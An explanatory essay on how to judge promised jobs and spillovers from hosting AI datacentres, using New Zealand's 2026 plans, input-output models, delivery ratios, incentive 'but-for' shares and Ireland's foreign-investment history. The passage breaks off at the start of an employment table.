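# What the Record of National Tech Hubs Implies for Forecasts About Hosting AI Datacentres

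## Tech hubs and the promises made for AI datacentres

A tech hub strategy is a government plan to concentrate technology firms and their jobs in a country, city or district. Many governments have tried one, often with Silicon Valley in mind. Some now apply the idea to AI datacentres, which are large buildings full of specialised computers that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models.

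New Zealand's plan is among the most recent. Invest New Zealand, the government agency that looks for foreign investors, released a prospectus for datacentres on 1 July 2026. At the launch, The Spinoff reported in *NZ Inc is going all in on AI data centres*, about 100 business leaders received a report on the potential to attract NZ$25 billion to NZ$35 billion of private investment over five years in datacentres and the power stations, fibre and transmission lines that serve them. Mike Fuge, chief executive of the power company Contact Energy, told the guests it was a "once-in-three-generations opportunity" and compared it to the start of frozen meat exports in the 1870s.

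Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a consultancy that has advised on the opportunity, estimated the investment and jobs in August. BCG's *New Zealand* (2026) assumes that the country adds one gigawatt of computing capacity within five years, probably at three sites, which would raise its share of world capacity from 0.15% to about 0.5%. The NZ$25–35 billion of investment excludes computer chips because BCG assumes that New Zealand would import all of them. BCG expects about 3,500 people at work at the peak of construction, around 2029, and up to 1,200 lasting jobs afterwards, which comes to NZ$21–29 million of investment for each lasting job. The gigawatt is an ambition that BCG derived from spare grid capacity and a market share it thought realistic, and six months earlier its figure was 600 megawatts. The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) uses much lower numbers. MBIE's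 *Data centres* (2026) projects that national datacentre demand will grow from 104 megawatts in 2025 to a little over 400 by 2035, though the projection leaves out most datacentres that would serve foreign customers.

The plan also relies on a comparison with Ireland and Singapore. In *Economic Growth The Key To Better Days Ahead* (January 2025), Prime Minister Christopher Luxon announced Invest New Zealand, which he described as "modelled off the success of Ireland and Singapore", and said that it would "roll out the welcome mat" for foreign investors. Angus Dowell, a doctoral student at the University of Auckland who studies how the big cloud companies expand, thinks the comparison is misleading. He first argued this in 2025, in *Why NZ can't emulate economies of Singapore, Ireland*, and applied the argument to the "AI hub" in August 2026, in *Why having an AI hub is no guarantee of wealth*.

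Dowell argues that neither Singapore nor Ireland became a hub simply by welcoming foreign capital. Singapore's state owns large stakes in banks, ports, airlines and telecoms through its investment funds, and it built an airport and an industrial estate as foundations for the hub. Ireland had low taxes, membership of the European Union and a position between Europe and the United States, and the American companies that came put real operations in Dublin. New Zealand is far from everywhere, and for nearly 13 years Amazon met much of the country's demand for cloud computing (computing that customers rent over the internet) from Sydney. Dowell would accept foreign investment, but he wants public stakes, or requirements to build local capability, so that more of the value stays in New Zealand.

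I think most readers will agree that an investment agency was a small part of what either country did. The government partly agrees, since MBIE's *Strong foundations to foster economic growth* lists education reform and trade alongside investment among the things to learn from Ireland, Singapore and Denmark. Dowell's account of why the two countries succeeded is harder to accept as it stands, because a list of what a successful country did can't show which of those things mattered.

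Oliver Hartwich, who heads the New Zealand Initiative think tank, draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. In an interview with *Newstalk ZB* (2025), he credited Ireland's transformation to its embrace of foreign investment.

The dispute mixes up whether a hub grew, whether it reached the size its backers had projected, and whether policy caused the growth. Nobody doubts that the hubs in Ireland and Singapore grew, but a government that cites them as proof needs to know whether policy was the cause. The future of New Zealand's plan is also uncertain. *New Zealand PM Luxon holds 'constructive' coalition talks with Opportunity's Wong* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that on 29 November 2026 Luxon was still looking for a partner to keep his coalition in power after an election without a clear winner.

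### Four things called a hub strategy

People use the phrase for at least four activities, and evidence about one of them may say little about another.

Some governments try to attract foreign direct investment (FDI), which is investment by a foreign company in premises and operations that it controls in the host country. Attracting FDI is the official purpose of Invest New Zealand. MBIE's *Promoting global trade and investment* describes the agency as a one-stop shop meant to raise productivity, research and the activity of multinational companies.

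Others build a district. The developers of Silicon Accra in Ghana, one of the cases in INSEAD Knowledge's *How to Build A Successful AI Hub*, plan office space for 20,000 people in the first phase and intend to subsidise start-ups with profits from hotels and apartments. The city of Medellín in Colombia set up an innovation district with its telecoms and utility companies in 2009.

Cluster policy is public support for related firms and research bodies located near one another. The support can be money, tax relief, visas or training, and need not include new buildings. Kazakhstan's Astana Hub offers incentives and foreign contacts more than space, and reported over 1,850 participating companies by late 2025. New Zealand has a similar policy, under which the government will spend up to NZ$70 million over seven years to bring AI researchers and businesses together, according to Inside Government's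 *Govt announces $70 million AI research investment* (2026).

Finally, a country can host infrastructure, such as an AI datacentre, by supplying land, electricity, cable connections and planning consent for machines that people elsewhere may own and use. New Zealand is therefore using an agency designed to attract firms to obtain infrastructure, and is citing two countries that did much more than host it. A foreign software office and a foreign-owned datacentre both count as FDI, but the office employs many more people.

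### What an AI datacentre is

An AI datacentre contains rows of racks that hold servers, most of them built around graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the heavy computation for AI. The servers depend on a substation, switchgear, backup generators, cooling plant, fire protection and fibre links. The industry measures a datacentre's size by the power its servers draw, in megawatts. BCG assumes that owners replace the chips every six years, so much of the spending recurs, and in a country that makes no such chips, that money goes abroad each time.

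The company that owns a datacentre may not be the one that uses it. A hyperscale datacentre is a large one that a cloud or AI company builds for its own computing. The owner of a colocation datacentre rents space to other companies, which bring their own machines. A tenant may in turn buy chips and rent them out by the hour. One firm that rents out chips this way, Sharon AI, signed a five-year contract worth US$1.32 billion in July 2026 to supply an AI laboratory with computing from New Zealand. Mitchell (2026), in *Sharon AI seals USD $1.32 billion cloud deal in NZ*, noted that the company had not named the laboratory, the datacentre's operator or the location. A host government may therefore know little about who will use a datacentre, let alone whether those users will hire locally.

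A datacentre needs many workers to build, mostly electricians, pipefitters and civil trades, but few to run, because the computing is automated and the people who direct it connect from elsewhere. BCG estimates about one job per megawatt once a site is running: 70% technicians working round-the-clock shifts, 20% contracted services and 10% management. That estimate may be too high. BCG's ratio would give about 280 permanent jobs at the proposed Invercargill datacentre, but MBIE officials expect around 50, along with about 1,500 in construction. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Meridian buys stake in Datagrid's Southland AI hub* that the final investment decision was still to come.

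### Jobs, domestic firms and spillovers

Supporters of hosting promise three returns. The first is jobs. The number of jobs that a company or agency says a project will create can stay in use even after the project is dropped. When Amazon opened its Auckland cloud service in September 2025, RNZ (2025) reported the company's statement that its NZ$7.5 billion investment would support an average of more than 1,000 full-time jobs. But Amazon never built the campuses it had planned for West Auckland. It rents space in other companies' datacentres, and none of the expected construction took place, according to a May 2026 briefing from MBIE officials to their minister (Office of the Minister for Economic Growth, 2026).

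The second return is domestic firms, meaning firms owned and run from the host country, which may supply the datacentre or grow up around it. The datacentre may also hurt them. Dowell argues that New Zealand's smaller cloud providers cannot match the multinationals on price, and so increasingly turn to securing land and constructing buildings for them.

A spillover, the third return, is a gain in skill, productivity or business that other firms get from a project without paying for it. For example, a hospital builder receives a spillover when it hires an electrician who learned high-voltage work on a datacentre site. A start-up's purchase of computing power at the market price is not in itself a spillover. MBIE officials expect spillovers to be strongest where datacentres are near skilled workers, researchers and firms that write software or develop AI. They think isolated facilities are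 unlikely to produce them.

Each of these returns can be counted gross or net, and for jobs the difference can be most of the total. Gross jobs are all the jobs at the new project, and net jobs are what remains after subtracting jobs lost elsewhere. Suppose a datacentre hires 100 electricians, and 80 of them leave housebuilders who cannot replace them. The project has created 100 gross jobs and 20 net ones. Something similar could easily happen in New Zealand. BCG cites a shortfall of about 6,000 electricians and expects demand at the 2029 peak to be around 30% above domestic supply, which is why it recommends training and immigration. MBIE officials pointed out that BCG's first report, in February, had not considered what else the country could do with the same skills, land and electricity.

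Some supporters of hosting accept that datacentres create few jobs relative to their output, and see this as an advantage. The firm Heuser Whittington, whose case Farrar (2026) reproduced in *The case for the data centre*, argues that the low ratio is a sign of high labour productivity and that it leaves more workers available for other production. This is a fair defence of datacentres, but it fits poorly with a campaign that advertises thousands of jobs. If workers are scarce enough for the argument to hold, most of the people a datacentre hires would otherwise have worked elsewhere.

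### Base rates and reference classes

To estimate how likely a promised return is to arrive, one can start with a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases. Those cases are called the reference class.

A doctoral student might expect to finish in four years. Of the last 50 students in the department, 15 did, so the base rate is 30%. But this student is part-time, and only one of the 10 part-timers finished in four years (10%), compared with 14 of the 40 full-timers (35%). The part-timers are more like this student, but there are so few of them that one more success would have doubled their rate. A sensible forecast probably starts between 10% and 30% and is then adjusted for anything particular to the student, such as a half-written thesis. The student might point to two friends who finished in four years, but the student picked them for that reason, so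 they are not evidence about the other 48.

Ireland and Singapore are two successful tech hubs, but two successes don't show how often such attempts succeed. INSEAD Knowledge reports that most earlier attempts to recreate Silicon Valley failed and names several, among them Ghana's Hope City, which never took off after its launch in 2013. These examples don't establish a base rate either, because that requires a count of all the attempts.

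### Two views of hosting

Supporters of hosting AI datacentres argue that it can start a new industry. They say electricity is becoming the scarce input for AI, so a country with renewable power and spare grid capacity can sell computing to the world. Long contracts with datacentres would help to finance new power stations, and local builders and engineers would learn specialised skills they could then export. BCG says Irish firms did this, citing a 2018 Irish government estimate of 6,600 jobs. Cheaper domestic computing may also help researchers and start-ups. According to an announcement on Tech New Zealand's website, the industry body DataCentres New Zealand has published a strategy with similar aims, including thousands of jobs and a new export industry.

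The other view is that hosting yields rent, meaning payment for land, power and buildings, and little else. Dowell describes the likely outcome as a "well-powered refrigerator for the global AI economy", with customers, software, strategic decisions and most of the profit staying abroad. Dowell concedes that local firms benefit from access to sophisticated services they could not build themselves, but argues that a firm that depends on a foreign platform must compete on the platform owner's terms.

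MBIE's officials take a position between the two. They call datacentres "enablers, not automatic growth engines" and think the result depends on what accompanies the datacentre. Their favourable example is Microsoft, which paired its Auckland datacentre with a commitment to train 100,000 New Zealanders and a contract that supported a new geothermal power station.

Much of the disagreement is about how much distance matters. BCG argues that New Zealand can serve foreign customers because a growing share of AI work can tolerate the delay of a long cable. If so, a start-up in Auckland can also use a datacentre in Sydney or Texas, and an AI company can use one in Southland without opening an office there. The case for hosting as an industry then has to rest on things that still need to be close, such as construction skills, power contracts, and data that must stay in the country for legal or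 prudential reasons. Wright (2026), in *NZ’s $30b dollar AI data centre dream*, describes the pitch as a bet that power and space will outweigh the pull of larger markets. Even if they do, it would still be unclear whether hosting produces spillovers.

Anyone making or judging such a forecast can start with the announced jobs and subtract those that never appear, those that other employers lose and those that would have come without the policy. The next step is to compare Ireland and Singapore, the examples governments cite most, with less flattering cases that belong in the same group: the "Silicon Beach" hubs of Los Angeles and Australia, hubs that governments planned and built, and cluster programmes that economists have evaluated. Evidence from places that already host datacentres is more directly relevant, and it has to cover taxes, electricity and access to computing as well as jobs.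 The forecaster can then choose a reference class and estimate the promised benefits.

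## From announced jobs to jobs that exist because of the policy

In June 2026 the consultancy Mandala estimated in *Demonstrating the local benefits of AI infrastructure in Wisconsin* that new datacentres would support 9,420 jobs a year in the state. Microsoft, which is building a campus in Mount Pleasant, commissioned the study, but the total also includes Meta's campus at Beaver Dam and one that Oracle and the datacentre developer Vantage are building at Port Washington.

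### Restating the claim

Checking a figure like this requires knowing which jobs it counts, where they are, when they will exist and how long they will last. Mandala's 9,420 is the average number of jobs during construction, from 2024 to 2028. Over those five years it comes to 47,100 job-years, each equal to one person working for one year. Once all the sites are running, Mandala expects 5,970 jobs. The datacentre companies would employ 1,850 of these workers, and suppliers would employ the rest, including 1,450 in the energy sector. The 1,850 figure, about a fifth of the headline number, is the right starting point for estimating how many Wisconsin residents the datacentre companies will employ directly in the 2030s.

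Virginia has more datacentres than anywhere else in the world. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's audit body, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), estimated that the industry contributes about 74,000 jobs a year.

| | Wisconsin (Mandala) | Virginia (JLARC) |
|---|---|---|
| Datacentres covered | Campuses of Microsoft, Meta, and Oracle with Vantage | The whole industry in the state |
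| Period | Forecast average, 2024–2028 | Average of fiscal years 2021–2023, modelled from reported spending |
| Headline | 9,420 (construction only) | 73,864 (construction and operation) |
| Construction and equipment | 9,420 a year | 59,047 a year |
| Operation | 5,970 a year | 14,817 a year |
| Datacentre companies' own employees | 1,850 | 4,373 |
| Jobs that come from workers' household spending | None in the operating total | 17,822 |

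JLARC could add construction jobs to operating jobs because companies in Virginia kept building data centres every year. It warned that the industry would have to keep growing to maintain that total. A place with one project can't add the two in the same way, since most of the builders will have left by the time the technicians are at work. BCG's figure of 3,500 construction workers for New Zealand is a peak, the number on site in the busiest year, so the average over the whole build must be lower.

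### How a model turns spending into "supported" jobs

Economists at the University of Virginia's Weldon Cooper Center estimated the Virginia figure of 59,047 for JLARC using IMPLAN, a commercial input-output model, rather than by counting workers. Mandala used the same general method.

An input-output model uses a table of what each industry buys from every other industry. Suppose a developer pays local builders $100 million, and local firms spend 30 cents of every dollar they earn at other local firms. The builders buy $30 million of steel, concrete and services, their suppliers buy $9 million from other local firms, and so on. Total sales come to $100 million ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about $143 million. If every $1 million of sales takes five people working for a year, the project supports 500 direct jobs at the builders and 214 indirect jobs in their supply chain.

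If workers' spending of their wages returns another 15 cents of each dollar of sales to local firms, the sum becomes 100 ÷ (1 − 0.45), or about $182 million, and the total rises to 909 jobs. The additional 195 are called induced jobs. The multiplier is the ratio of total to direct jobs, which here is 1.43 without household spending (Type I) and 1.82 with it (Type II).

The version of IMPLAN that JLARC used has 546 industries instead of one, so the calculation uses matrices. If *A* is the table of local purchases per dollar of output and *d* is the list of new spending by industry, then total output is *x* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*d*, where *I* is the identity matrix. Multiplying each industry's output by its jobs per dollar of output and adding the results gives the number of jobs in the press release.

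Much depends on *d*. Datacentre companies in Virginia spent about $12.7 billion on buildings over the three years and $44 billion on equipment, most of which came from elsewhere. The economists counted all the building work and a quarter of the equipment as spending in Virginia, and left out land. That comes to $7.9 billion a year and 35,110 direct jobs. The one-quarter share is a judgement, and the equipment counted under it accounts for nearly half of the direct spending and about 7,000 of the direct jobs.

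The employment multiplier also depends on which industry category analysts use. They often put datacentres under data processing and hosting, but JLARC found that only 15% of Virginia's jobs in that category in 2016 were datacentre jobs. In the standard IMPLAN data, electricity was under 1% of the category's spending, whereas it is about 40% of a datacentre's operating costs. Correcting for this cut the employment multiplier for operations by about 20%.

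Estimates for the same state can therefore be far apart. The Northern Virginia Technology Council, an industry group, estimated that datacentres supported 78,140 jobs in Virginia in 2023 (*Virginia Data Centers Supported 78,140 Jobs and $31.4 Billion in Economic Output*). PwC's estimate for the same year is 146,670 jobs, or 174,480 with the effects of datacentres in other states (*Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States, 2023-2024*, 2026). A forecaster who takes a jobs-per-datacentre ratio from one of these studies may be out by a factor of two because of that choice alone.

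### Why the model takes no workers from other employers

In the formula, more spending always means more output and more jobs. It has no term for the number of workers available. If a datacentre contractor hires an electrician away from a housebuilder, the model adds a job at the contractor without subtracting one at the housebuilder.

The producers of these models acknowledge this. IMPLAN tells users that the method assumes unlimited materials and labour, and that they must decide whether this is reasonable, especially for large projects. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes its own multipliers, and two of its economists wrote a guide for practitioners, *Input-Output Models for Impact Analysis* (Bess and Ambargis, 2011). They explained that the method assumes firms have spare capacity and can hire at the existing wage. Many analysts treat the results as upper bounds because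 such assumptions can inflate them. Bess and Ambargis also thought the method would overstate the effect of short construction projects, since firms may lengthen their employees' hours instead of hiring. The bureau still recommends its multipliers for small to medium changes (BEA, 2025). A gigawatt of datacentres would be a large change in New Zealand, where demand for electricians may exceed domestic supply by around 30%.

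The supply of workers does grow in time. An electricians' union in Northern Virginia told JLARC that its apprentice intake had grown from 300 to 500 per course, largely because of datacentres. Mandala's study describes a case in Wisconsin where the builder Boldt put 200 craft workers on Microsoft's site and recruited 17 people with no construction experience through a training scheme. Most of the others had presumably been working in construction already, though some may have been short of work. It is therefore fair to call these jobs "supported", as long as readers don't take that to mean "created".

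The economist Michael Hicks made the same criticism in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, arguing that input-output studies count gross jobs. He estimated that the net effect of datacentres on information-sector jobs in Texas counties was near zero.

### How many announced jobs arrive

Governments often present announced jobs as results. In November 2026 the administration of North Carolina's governor publicised more than 50,000 jobs announced in two years (Eanes, 2026, *Gov. Josh Stein says more than 50,000 jobs announced in North Carolina*). One can check such a figure with the delivery ratio, which is the number of jobs that exist at a stated date divided by the number announced for that date.

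Ireland's Industrial Development Authority (IDA) gave grants to firms that promised jobs, and used to publicise the number of jobs it had approved. In 1980 a member of parliament asked how many of those jobs had been filled. According to *New Jobs*, in the official record of the Oireachtas (the Irish parliament), the minister replied that agencies had approved 37,570 jobs in 1979, while grant-aided firms had filled 16,800 new jobs that year. He reasonably pointed out that most of the jobs filled in 1979 came from earlier approvals. The IDA estimated that firms filled about 20% of approved jobs in the year of approval, and that medium and large projects had filled some 60% within five years. About 15% of approved jobs belonged to projects that never went ahead.

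When a deputy asked whether a third of approved jobs had never materialised, the minister said no, the figure was 15%. But if 15% of jobs disappeared with abandoned projects, and large projects had filled only 60% of their jobs after five years, then roughly a quarter were missing from projects that went ahead. This is approximate because the two percentages cover slightly different groups. Counting only cancellations would have missed most of the shortfall.

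Filled jobs can also coincide with job losses elsewhere. The economist Kieran Kennedy noted that the IDA approved a record 78,000 jobs in 1969–74, while manufacturing employment grew by only 5,500. The agency's own figures, which Kennedy (1975) reproduced in *A Symposium on Increasing Employment in Ireland*, show 58,500 gross new jobs and 53,000 losses in the four years from 1971. A count of approvals is therefore a poor guide to total employment, though the figures don't show that the new plants destroyed old jobs, because some of the losses came from the world recession of 1974 and competition from imports.

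The government's advisory council then ordered a wider review from Telesis, an American consultancy. Nolan (1983), in *The telesis report*, called the resulting study, NESC's *A Review of Industrial Policy* (1982), "the first large-scale attempt" at a comprehensive assessment of Irish industry and industrial policy, and thought it mattered that the consultants had no ties to Irish institutions. They found that the approvals had led to far fewer lasting jobs than they implied, and that the foreign plants did little skilled work in Ireland and bought little there. They recommended moving public money towards Irish-owned exporters. The finding about local purchases is probably more relevant to datacentres than the one about jobs, because a datacentre's main purchase is imported chips.

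In 1995 the minister for enterprise told the Oireachtas that job approvals had "long ceased to be used as a measure of performance" (Oireachtas, 1995). From 1990 to 1994 the IDA approved about 47,700 jobs, and client firms created about 38,100, including some recovered ones. The number created was 80% of the number approved, although many of the jobs created came from approvals before 1990. A year later, the Oireachtas (1996) recorded a survey of projects with more than 150 employees. By October 1996, firms had filled 51% of the jobs in projects announced in 1995 and 28% of those in projects announced in 1996. This was much faster than in the 1970s, though if the threshold of 150 referred to people already at work, the survey would have left out projects that failed early.

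Northern Ireland's record is worse, and it comes from auditors rather than the development agency. The Irish Times reported a Northern Ireland Audit Office survey of 37 projects that the Industrial Development Board had supported between April 1988 and March 1997. Only 17 were still operating in March 1997, and four had reached their job targets. On average, a project's employment peaked at 40% of the promised jobs and had fallen to 17% by March 1997.

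The fall from 40% to 17% shows why a delivery ratio needs a date. Counting each project's jobs in its best year gives more than twice as many as the auditors found at the end. Some of the later projects may not have had time to recruit, which would make 17% too harsh, and Northern Ireland was violent for most of those years. Even so, timing alone can't easily explain the results, because 20 of the 37 projects had closed or had never operated.

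### The jobs that nobody announced

A serious objection to judging an agency by these ratios is that it may not announce every investment it secures. In 2013, according to the Oireachtas, IDA Ireland (the IDA's successor) secured 164 investments but announced only 58 of them. The announcements promised 5,600 jobs, and IDA client companies created 13,367 that year. The Oireachtas also recorded 157 announcements promising almost 13,000 jobs in 2010 and 2011, when clients created 24,292.

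So announcements can understate how many jobs an agency's clients create. Many firms expand without a press release, and jobs take three to five years to follow an investment decision, so those created in 2013 came largely from projects won around 2009. But the 13,367 figure includes hiring by companies that had been in Ireland for decades as well as by new arrivals, and it doesn't subtract jobs lost to closures and redundancies. It therefore doesn't show that 239% of announced jobs were delivered. A forecaster estimating the total employment of foreign firms in Ireland should include unannounced projects, but they don't help in estimating how many people one announced datacentre will employ.

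Single announcements in Ireland can still go badly. Seven small foreign firms were to create 206 jobs within three years of October 2020. *IDA and Varadkar promised more than 200 jobs in one announcement* (2023), by the investigative website The Ditch, found that less than a quarter of them existed shortly before the deadline. IDA replied that many other projects go on to exceed their announced numbers. That may well be true, and publishing the results of every announcement would show whether it is.

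### Foxconn in Wisconsin

The best-known American case is in Mount Pleasant, the same village as Microsoft's campus. In 2017 the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer Foxconn agreed to spend $10 billion on an LCD screen factory there and to employ 13,000 people. The state offered up to $2.85 billion in tax credits, and local help brought the package to around $4 billion, according to PBS Wisconsin's *How much smaller is the new contract between Wisconsin and Foxconn*.

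The contract set yearly job targets, so we can calculate a proper delivery ratio. PolitiFact reported that Foxconn needed 1,040 employees at the end of 2018 and 2,080 a year later to earn the maximum credits. Foxconn had 189 at the end of 2018, of whom 113 qualified. At the end of 2019 it had 281, or 14% of the target, according to the state's audit, reported by UpNorthNews. That was also below the 520 required to earn any credit.

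In 2021 the state and the company rewrote the deal, reducing it to 1,454 jobs and at most $80 million. The Wisconsin Economic Development Corporation verified 1,242 jobs at the end of 2024 (WEDC, 2025). That is 85% of the revised target with a year left, but just under 10% of the original promise. An official defending the project could honestly quote the 85%. A forecaster should compare job counts with the original promise, which persuaded the government to sign, because a new proposal will come with that kind of number.

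The plant is now growing because Foxconn makes AI servers there. Schulz (2026), in *Foxconn Claims It Will Add 700 Jobs in Wisconsin*, reported that the company had more than 1,000 employees in the county and planned to add 700 by mid-2027. A further contract revision sets a target of 2,616 jobs by the end of 2029, a fifth of the original number. Wisconsin partly protected itself by paying credits only for jobs and investment it had verified, but this could not recover the land and political attention given to the project. The credits totalled $62.9 million by the end of 2024.

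Foxconn is famous because it went wrong, so it would be a poor base rate on its own. In *WEDC's Poor Jobs Accountability Record Makes Foxconn Deal a Scandal*, the campaign group Citizen Action of Wisconsin looked at 337 other Wisconsin awards that had job targets and were at least three years old. It found that 60% of the recipients had missed their targets, by a total of 14,744 jobs. The group opposed the Foxconn deal, but it used the state's own data, and its finding also means that 40% of recipients met their targets.

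Datacentres probably fall short of their announced jobs for different reasons than factories do. A factory can open and then hire half the people it planned, as demand for its product changes. A datacentre needs a fairly fixed crew to run, so most of its permanent jobs should exist if it is built. The greater risk is that the company cancels, delays or shrinks the project, as Amazon did with its campuses in West Auckland. A ratio taken from factories may therefore be too low for a datacentre already under construction and too high for one that has only been announced.

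### Jobs that would have come anyway

Even if a company builds the datacentre and fills every post, those jobs exist because of the policy only if the company would otherwise have built elsewhere or not at all. The but-for share is the proportion of subsidised projects for which this is true.

Timothy Bartik, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, collected 34 estimates from 30 studies of American state and local incentives for his 2018 paper *'But For' Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*. He concluded that typical incentives change the decisions of between 2% and 25% of the firms that receive them, so at least three firms in four would have made a similar choice without the money. He also judged that many of the studies were biased towards finding a large effect, which is a reason not to treat 25% as a cautious estimate.

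The share may be higher for datacentres. A datacentre that trains AI models doesn't need to be near its users, so its owner can compare many places, and equipment is such a large part of the cost that a sales tax exemption is worth a lot. JLARC calculated that Virginia's exemption saves $9 million to $15.5 million on a datacentre costing $250 million to $325 million, with further savings whenever the owner replaces the computers. Most states now offer something similar, so a state without an exemption may not be considered. Company representatives told JLARC that the exemption was a key consideration, although they had an interest in saying so. JLARC's earlier evaluation, *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019), called the exemption "relatively effective".

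But a company also needs power, land, fibre and a workforce, and northern Virginia had unusually large supplies of them. Estimates of how much an exemption matters vary widely. Based on the Virginia research, analysts in Georgia assumed in 2022 that the state's exemption was responsible for 90% of its datacentre construction. A later model for Georgia put the share at 30%, which cuts the number of jobs attributed to the policy by two-thirds for the same buildings.

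We can calculate the effect of this assumption for Virginia. JLARC estimated that collecting the exempted tax, an average of $573 million a year, and spending it on other things would have supported 5,134 jobs. It subtracted these from its total of 73,864 and reported about 69,000 net jobs. But the net figure still credits the exemption with every datacentre in the state. If a share *b* of the industry came because of the exemption, Virginia gained *b* × 73,864 jobs. The state lost tax only on the remaining datacentres, since those that came because of the exemption would otherwise have bought nothing there. Spending that lost tax on other things would have supported (1 − *b*) × 5,134 jobs, which should be subtracted from the gain.

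With *b* at 90%, the exemption accounts for about 66,000 jobs. At 30% it accounts for about 18,600, and at 25%, the top of Bartik's range, about 14,600. At 2%, Virginia would have had about 3,600 more jobs if it had taxed the datacentres and spent the money. The exemption has no net effect on jobs at around 6.5%, which is fairly low, so it may well have raised employment. These figures rely on the model's job numbers, including its assumption that every worker would otherwise have been idle.

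Bartik's range comes from firms choosing among American states. A company deciding between New Zealand and Australia faces bigger differences in power, distance and law, so a modest subsidy might matter less. The range also covers only grants and tax breaks, not changes that make a project possible at all, such as a new transmission line or planning permission, for which the but-for share could be close to 100%. A forecaster therefore needs to know what the government is contributing.

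The but-for share and the delivery ratio may not be independent. A project that needs a subsidy to proceed is likely to be less profitable than one that doesn't, and so more likely to shrink or close. If so, multiplying an average delivery ratio by an average but-for share will overstate the number of jobs the policy created.

### Local multipliers

A new job can lead to others nearby, because the worker eats in local cafés and hires local plumbers, and the employer buys from local firms. The local multiplier is the number of other local jobs that follow from one new job in a project. Input-output models calculate it from purchasing tables. Economists can also estimate it from how the rest of a city's employment changed when an industry grew.

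Enrico Moretti (2010), in *Local Multipliers*, estimated how many local service jobs each new manufacturing job created in American cities between 1980 and 2000. A simple comparison would mislead, because a thriving city gains factories and cafés at the same time. So Moretti predicted each city's industrial growth from its earlier mix of industries and their national growth rates, and used only that predicted growth. He found that one additional manufacturing job led to about 1.6 jobs in local services, and a skilled job to about 2.5. The effect works partly through wages, so highly paid workers create more local jobs. It is weaker where housing and labour are scarce, because higher rents and wages then push other employers out.

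Later estimates are lower. *Realistic Local Job Multipliers* (2019), by Bartik and Nathan Sotherland, puts the multiplier at 1.3 to 1.7. That range includes the original job, so it means 0.3 to 0.7 additional jobs, less than half of Moretti's 1.6. Anyone who borrows a multiplier needs to know whether it counts the original job, because reading Moretti's 1.6 as a total understates his result by a whole job, and reading Bartik and Sotherland's 1.7 as additional jobs more than doubles theirs.

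Datacentre multipliers can also look very high because contractors who work on site are counted as indirect jobs. In JLARC's model, 4,373 operating jobs lead to a total of 14,817, a ratio of 3.4. About half the people who work full-time inside a datacentre are contractors, such as electricians and security guards, and the model counts them as indirect. JLARC separately estimated that over 8,000 people worked on site, and using that figure brings the ratio below two. BCG's estimate for New Zealand already includes the contractors, so multiplying its 1,200 lasting jobs by 3.4 would give about 4,100 but count many of them twice. Bartik and Sotherland's range of multipliers would give 1,560 to 2,040.

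A multiplier estimated from permanent jobs over a decade also shouldn't be applied to the construction phase. A bakery may hire someone because 100 technicians have moved to the town, but it is less likely to hire for a construction crew that leaves after 18 months.

### Skipping a step or counting it twice

If a hypothetical project has 1,000 announced permanent jobs, a delivery ratio of 60%, a but-for share of 25% and a total multiplier of 1.5, then 225 jobs exist because of the policy. Leaving out the but-for share gives 900, which is a reasonable estimate of the jobs connected to the project but not of those the policy caused. Leaving out the delivery ratio gives 375. The but-for share is the most uncertain of these numbers and matters most to the result, which would be 18 jobs if the share were 2%.

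Double counting is harder to spot, because each number can be right on its own. The most common mistake is to multiply a figure for "supported" jobs by a local multiplier. Mandala's 5,970 operating jobs already include suppliers, so any multiplier should apply to the 1,850 instead. Double counting also happens when two projects' totals include the same jobs. The 1,450 energy jobs in Mandala's total may reappear in a power company's announcement of a new plant, and a government that adds up its press releases will count them twice.

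Forecasters can also deduct the same loss twice. If they remove a cancelled project and then apply a delivery ratio that already allows for cancellations, they reduce the job count for the remaining projects because of a failure they have already counted. The same happens with workers drawn from other employers. Moretti measured all the service jobs in a city, including those lost when rents and wages rose, so his multiplier already accounts for much of the loss in local services. An input-output multiplier accounts for none of it, so a forecaster who uses one still has to subtract workers drawn from other employers, such as electricians who left housebuilders.

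## Ireland: jobs, domestic firms and spillovers from foreign investment

Ireland began to court foreign companies because it was short of jobs. In the 1930s the government had put high tariffs on manufactured goods, and it passed the Control of Manufactures Acts to stop foreign companies from avoiding the tariffs by opening factories in Ireland. The protected Irish firms didn't create enough jobs to replace those disappearing from farms, and by the mid-1950s unemployment and emigration were both high. The government then reversed the policy. *Reflections on Irish Industrial Policy towards Foreign Direct Investment* (Ruane and Görg, 1997) traces how the new approach developed over the next 40 years.

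### How the strategy worked

Tax relief was the main attraction. From the mid-1950s a company paid no tax on profits from new export sales for ten years, when the ordinary rate was around 50%. The government later extended the relief to 15 years, with partial relief for five more. The European Commission eventually objected that the relief favoured exports over home sales, and from the early 1980s new manufacturers paid 10% on all their profits instead. Companies could plan around these terms because the government promised in the 1980s to keep the 10% rate until 2000, and in 1990 extended the promise to 2010.

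Every eligible company received the tax relief automatically, but the IDA negotiated grants one project at a time. In the 1950s and 1960s it nearly always paid the maximum share of the cost of machinery. Later it offered more to projects that promised more jobs, which gave companies a reason to exaggerate how many they would create. The agency responded by capping the grant per job as well as per pound of machinery, and by signing contracts that required companies to repay the money if they missed their job targets. Unlike Wisconsin's credits for Foxconn, these grants gave companies cash when they were buying equipment, but the state had to recover the money if the jobs didn't appear.

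In the 1970s the IDA chose electronics and pharmaceuticals as its main targets and the United States as the most likely source of projects. Its staff looked for fast-growing markets, identified strong companies in them, approached their executives and invited them to Ireland to discuss a specific plant. The agency pursued Intel, Hewlett-Packard and IBM for more than a decade.

When Ireland joined the European Economic Community in 1973, its foreign-owned factories gained a market far larger than Ireland's own. By 1993 foreign-owned manufacturers exported more than 85% of what they made. Software and cloud companies came later and settled mostly in Dublin, where Google, Meta and Microsoft run large regional headquarters. None of this required the Irish state to own companies, as the Singaporean state did.

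### Jobs: a large gain that took decades

The table shows employment in foreign-owned and Irish-owned firms. The figures for 1975 and 1995 are from Ruane and Görg, and those for 1999 are from The Irish Times' *Are we too reliant on multinationals?* The last two rows are from the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Annual Employment Survey 2025*, which covers permanent full-time jobs in firms that state agencies support. It counts some construction and energy firms as industry, so comparisons between 1999 and 2016 are rough.

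| Year | Foreign-owned, industry | Foreign-owned, services | Irish-owned, industry |
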